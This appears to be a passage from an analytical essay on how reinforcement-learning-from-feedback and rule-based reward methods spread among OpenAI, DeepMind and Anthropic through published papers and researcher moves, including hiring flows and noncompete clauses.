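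The four researchers who joined OpenAI from Google Brain before ChatGPT's release can't have introduced RLHF there, because OpenAI had already published InstructGPT in March 2022. Google Brain is also an unlikely source of the method, since Google had trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning. The four more likely learned OpenAI's procedure there and contributed their experience of training large models.

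Zoph, Fedus, Gontijo Lopes and Gu are all credited with work on infrastructure for "model-graded evaluation," in which one model grades another's replies, much as an RBRM does during training. Chong Zhang, who jointly led the work on refusals, is credited with this work too. The former Google researchers may therefore have helped make GPT-4 a reliable grader, but this is a general skill they could have used without knowing anything about Sparrow.

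The credits show that Gu was at OpenAI by March 2023, but not when he joined. The Information reported that at least four more Google Brain researchers had joined OpenAI in the weeks before the article. If Gu was one of them, he almost certainly arrived too late to help design the RBRM.

Rae's connection to Sparrow is more direct, because Glaese and colleagues thank him for "wonderful early brainstorming". Those conversations might have covered the idea of separate rules, or they might have been about something else. At OpenAI he also worked on capability evaluations and on checking whether test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data. Like Menick, he could have told a colleague about Sparrow without it appearing in any list of credits.

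Matching names across papers suggests other possible moves. A "T. Cai" co-wrote DeepMind's paper on using one language model to find another's failures, and Trevor Cai was the throughput lead for GPT-4's pretraining. They are probably the same person, although an initial and a common surname are weak evidence. OpenAI also cited the DeepMind paper when it introduced RBRMs, but making pretraining run faster has little to do with refusals.

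None of Sparrow's four lead authors is listed in the GPT-4 credits. Glaese and Trębacz later worked on Gemini at Google. Trębacz seems to have joined OpenAI after that, too late to have contributed to GPT-4.

The refusals list is the best evidence that OpenAI did not get the idea from a researcher who changed employers. At least two of the 14 people on it had worked for Alphabet, but Leike left DeepMind more than a year before it published Sparrow, and Zoph had worked at Google Brain, not DeepMind. OpenAI therefore more likely got the idea from the Sparrow paper, although Menick or Rae may have helped colleagues understand it.

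### What people know that papers leave out

A rival can learn a complete algorithm from a paper. OpenAI's engineers could read how Sparrow's rule reward model worked and replace its human labels with GPT-4's judgments. It is much harder to learn from a paper how long to keep revising the instructions for raters, or whether an unexpected result is a bug.

Irving gave examples of this kind of knowledge in his interview with Filan. His main lesson from GopherCite was that data quality improves each time researchers go back and work on it with the raters. He also regarded writing the instructions as a research task. After several rounds, the instructions can become too long and detailed for anyone to absorb on a first reading, and a published set shows only the final version.

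Experience building software is also useful to a new employer. An employee can't lawfully take a program to a competitor, but someone who has built one knows which parts took months to get right and can build the next one faster. Irving's group had built a program for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning and used it for several projects. To train a model to attack other models, the researchers replaced the usual reward with one for provoking a bad reply. As far as Irving remembered, they changed little else.

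Failures are especially easy to leave out of a paper. In August 2026, Irving told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, about an attempt to teach Sparrow poetry. The model had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after DeepMind's researchers trained it on some poetry, it was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". Anyone who had seen this would know to repeat the safety tests whenever a model learned a new kind of task. Google had a similar problem with Gemini when requests included images.

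Irving and Amodei disagreed at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained on good behavior would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Amodei was more optimistic. Irving said that training models had made him more skeptical, a lesson he could take to any employer. He was recalling this about four years later, so the details may not be exact.

Experienced staff can also quickly say how much data to buy. Meta learned the algorithms for Llama 2 largely from papers, but its researchers had to work out the scale of data collection themselves. A former member of OpenAI's or Anthropic's data team could have told them roughly when more comparisons stopped helping, though the answer might have been different for Meta's model.

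Companies pay a great deal for such judgment. In *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, an article on a run of departures in June 2026, Axios explained that the most sought-after researchers have a sense of which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. These are plausible reasons for the high salaries, but they are hard to test because a company may also want a famous researcher to attract investors or to keep them from working for a rival.

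### Leike and Schulman go to Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic hired two people who had led much of OpenAI's work on human feedback. One of them, Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May, as the company was dissolving Superalignment, the team he led with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. He complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Wccftech reported that he joined Anthropic to lead its alignment efforts.

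Leike moved from one safety job to another. He could not have introduced RLHF or AI feedback to Anthropic, which had published on both in 2022. He had also told Filan the year before that RLHF would not be enough for systems much more capable than people, because it relies on people understanding what the system is doing. He wanted to use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, and eventually to have it do much of the alignment research. If he brought anything from OpenAI to Anthropic, it was probably this research program and his experience of pursuing it.

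John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, followed in August. Fortune (2024) reported his departure and that of Peter Deng, OpenAI's vice president of consumer product. According to Schulman's biography at Stanford's HAI research institute, he led the creation of ChatGPT and co-led OpenAI's post-training team from 2022 to 2024. This supports Christiano's recollection that Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Wccftech wrote that Schulman took over post-training only after Leike left, but the biography is more reliable on this point.

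Schulman is hard to classify as either a safety or a product researcher. His team trained the models that OpenAI sold, and he also led reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-4. In his farewell note, he said he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment. His biography describes his work at Anthropic as aligning language models, with an interest in better written specifications of model behavior. It gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI as examples.

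Schulman co-wrote OpenAI's paper on Rule-Based Rewards, which came out the month before he left for Anthropic. Anthropic could learn the formulas from the paper and ask him about the parts that had been difficult. If Anthropic later adopted something similar, the timing test could not separate his influence from the paper's. He left Anthropic after about six months, which limited how much he could change there.

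Other safety staff were leaving OpenAI at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). People who leave a safety team don't necessarily join a competitor. Irving, for example, had left DeepMind that year for the UK government's AI Safety Institute.

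The researchers who had come from Google in 2022 also moved on. Zoph was OpenAI's vice president of research for post-training when he left in September 2024. In February 2025, Menick joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Zoph and Metz also worked there before returning to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). By June, Zoph was leaving OpenAI again. With this much movement, it may not make much sense to ask which company a piece of know-how belongs to.

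### Flows between companies and noncompetes

The venture capital firm SignalFire measured some of this movement in a 2025 report on hiring, which Nolan (2025) summarized in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had also kept 80 percent of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

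If SignalFire compared numbers of people, part of Anthropic's advantage in these ratios could reflect its smaller size. Suppose a company with 3,000 engineers and a rival with 1,000 each lose 1 percent of their engineers to the other. Thirty people move to the smaller company and ten to the larger, a ratio of 3 to 1, even though engineers at both are equally likely to move. A fast-growing company also has more jobs to offer. Still, ratios of 8 and 11 to 1 are large enough that Anthropic probably was more attractive as well. Nolan suggests that its commitment to safety, the autonomy it gave its researchers and the popularity of its Claude models all helped.

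The figures cover engineers in general, so they don't show how many of those who moved had worked on safety or post-training. They also describe a later period than the one in which the main methods spread. Most of the movement was toward Anthropic, which had published Constitutional AI, so the newcomers were more likely to bring other companies' practices to Anthropic than to take its methods elsewhere.

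Counting the researchers who changed employers does not measure how much knowledge they transferred. A researcher who joins a rival might change how it trains every model or spend two years on an unrelated project. Measuring the effect would require comparing a company's training before and after someone arrived, and allowing for what its staff could have learned from papers in the meantime. A study would need internal records of when each team first tried a method, which companies have little reason to share.

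Google DeepMind has tried to slow such transfers. Nolan relayed reports that it was enforcing noncompete clauses of six to 12 months on some AI researchers while continuing to pay their salaries. Menick's gap between DeepMind and OpenAI was about four months, which is shorter than the reported terms and could have been a notice period, a holiday or something else.

A 12-month noncompete would do little to protect a published method. OpenAI released a model using its version of Sparrow's rules within six months of the paper, when a DeepMind researcher whose noncompete began on the day of publication would still have been barred from joining a competitor. The clause is better at protecting unpublished results, which lose some of their value as models change. It also makes papers relatively more important in spreading methods between companies, because a competitor can read a paper immediately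 but would have to wait a year for its author.
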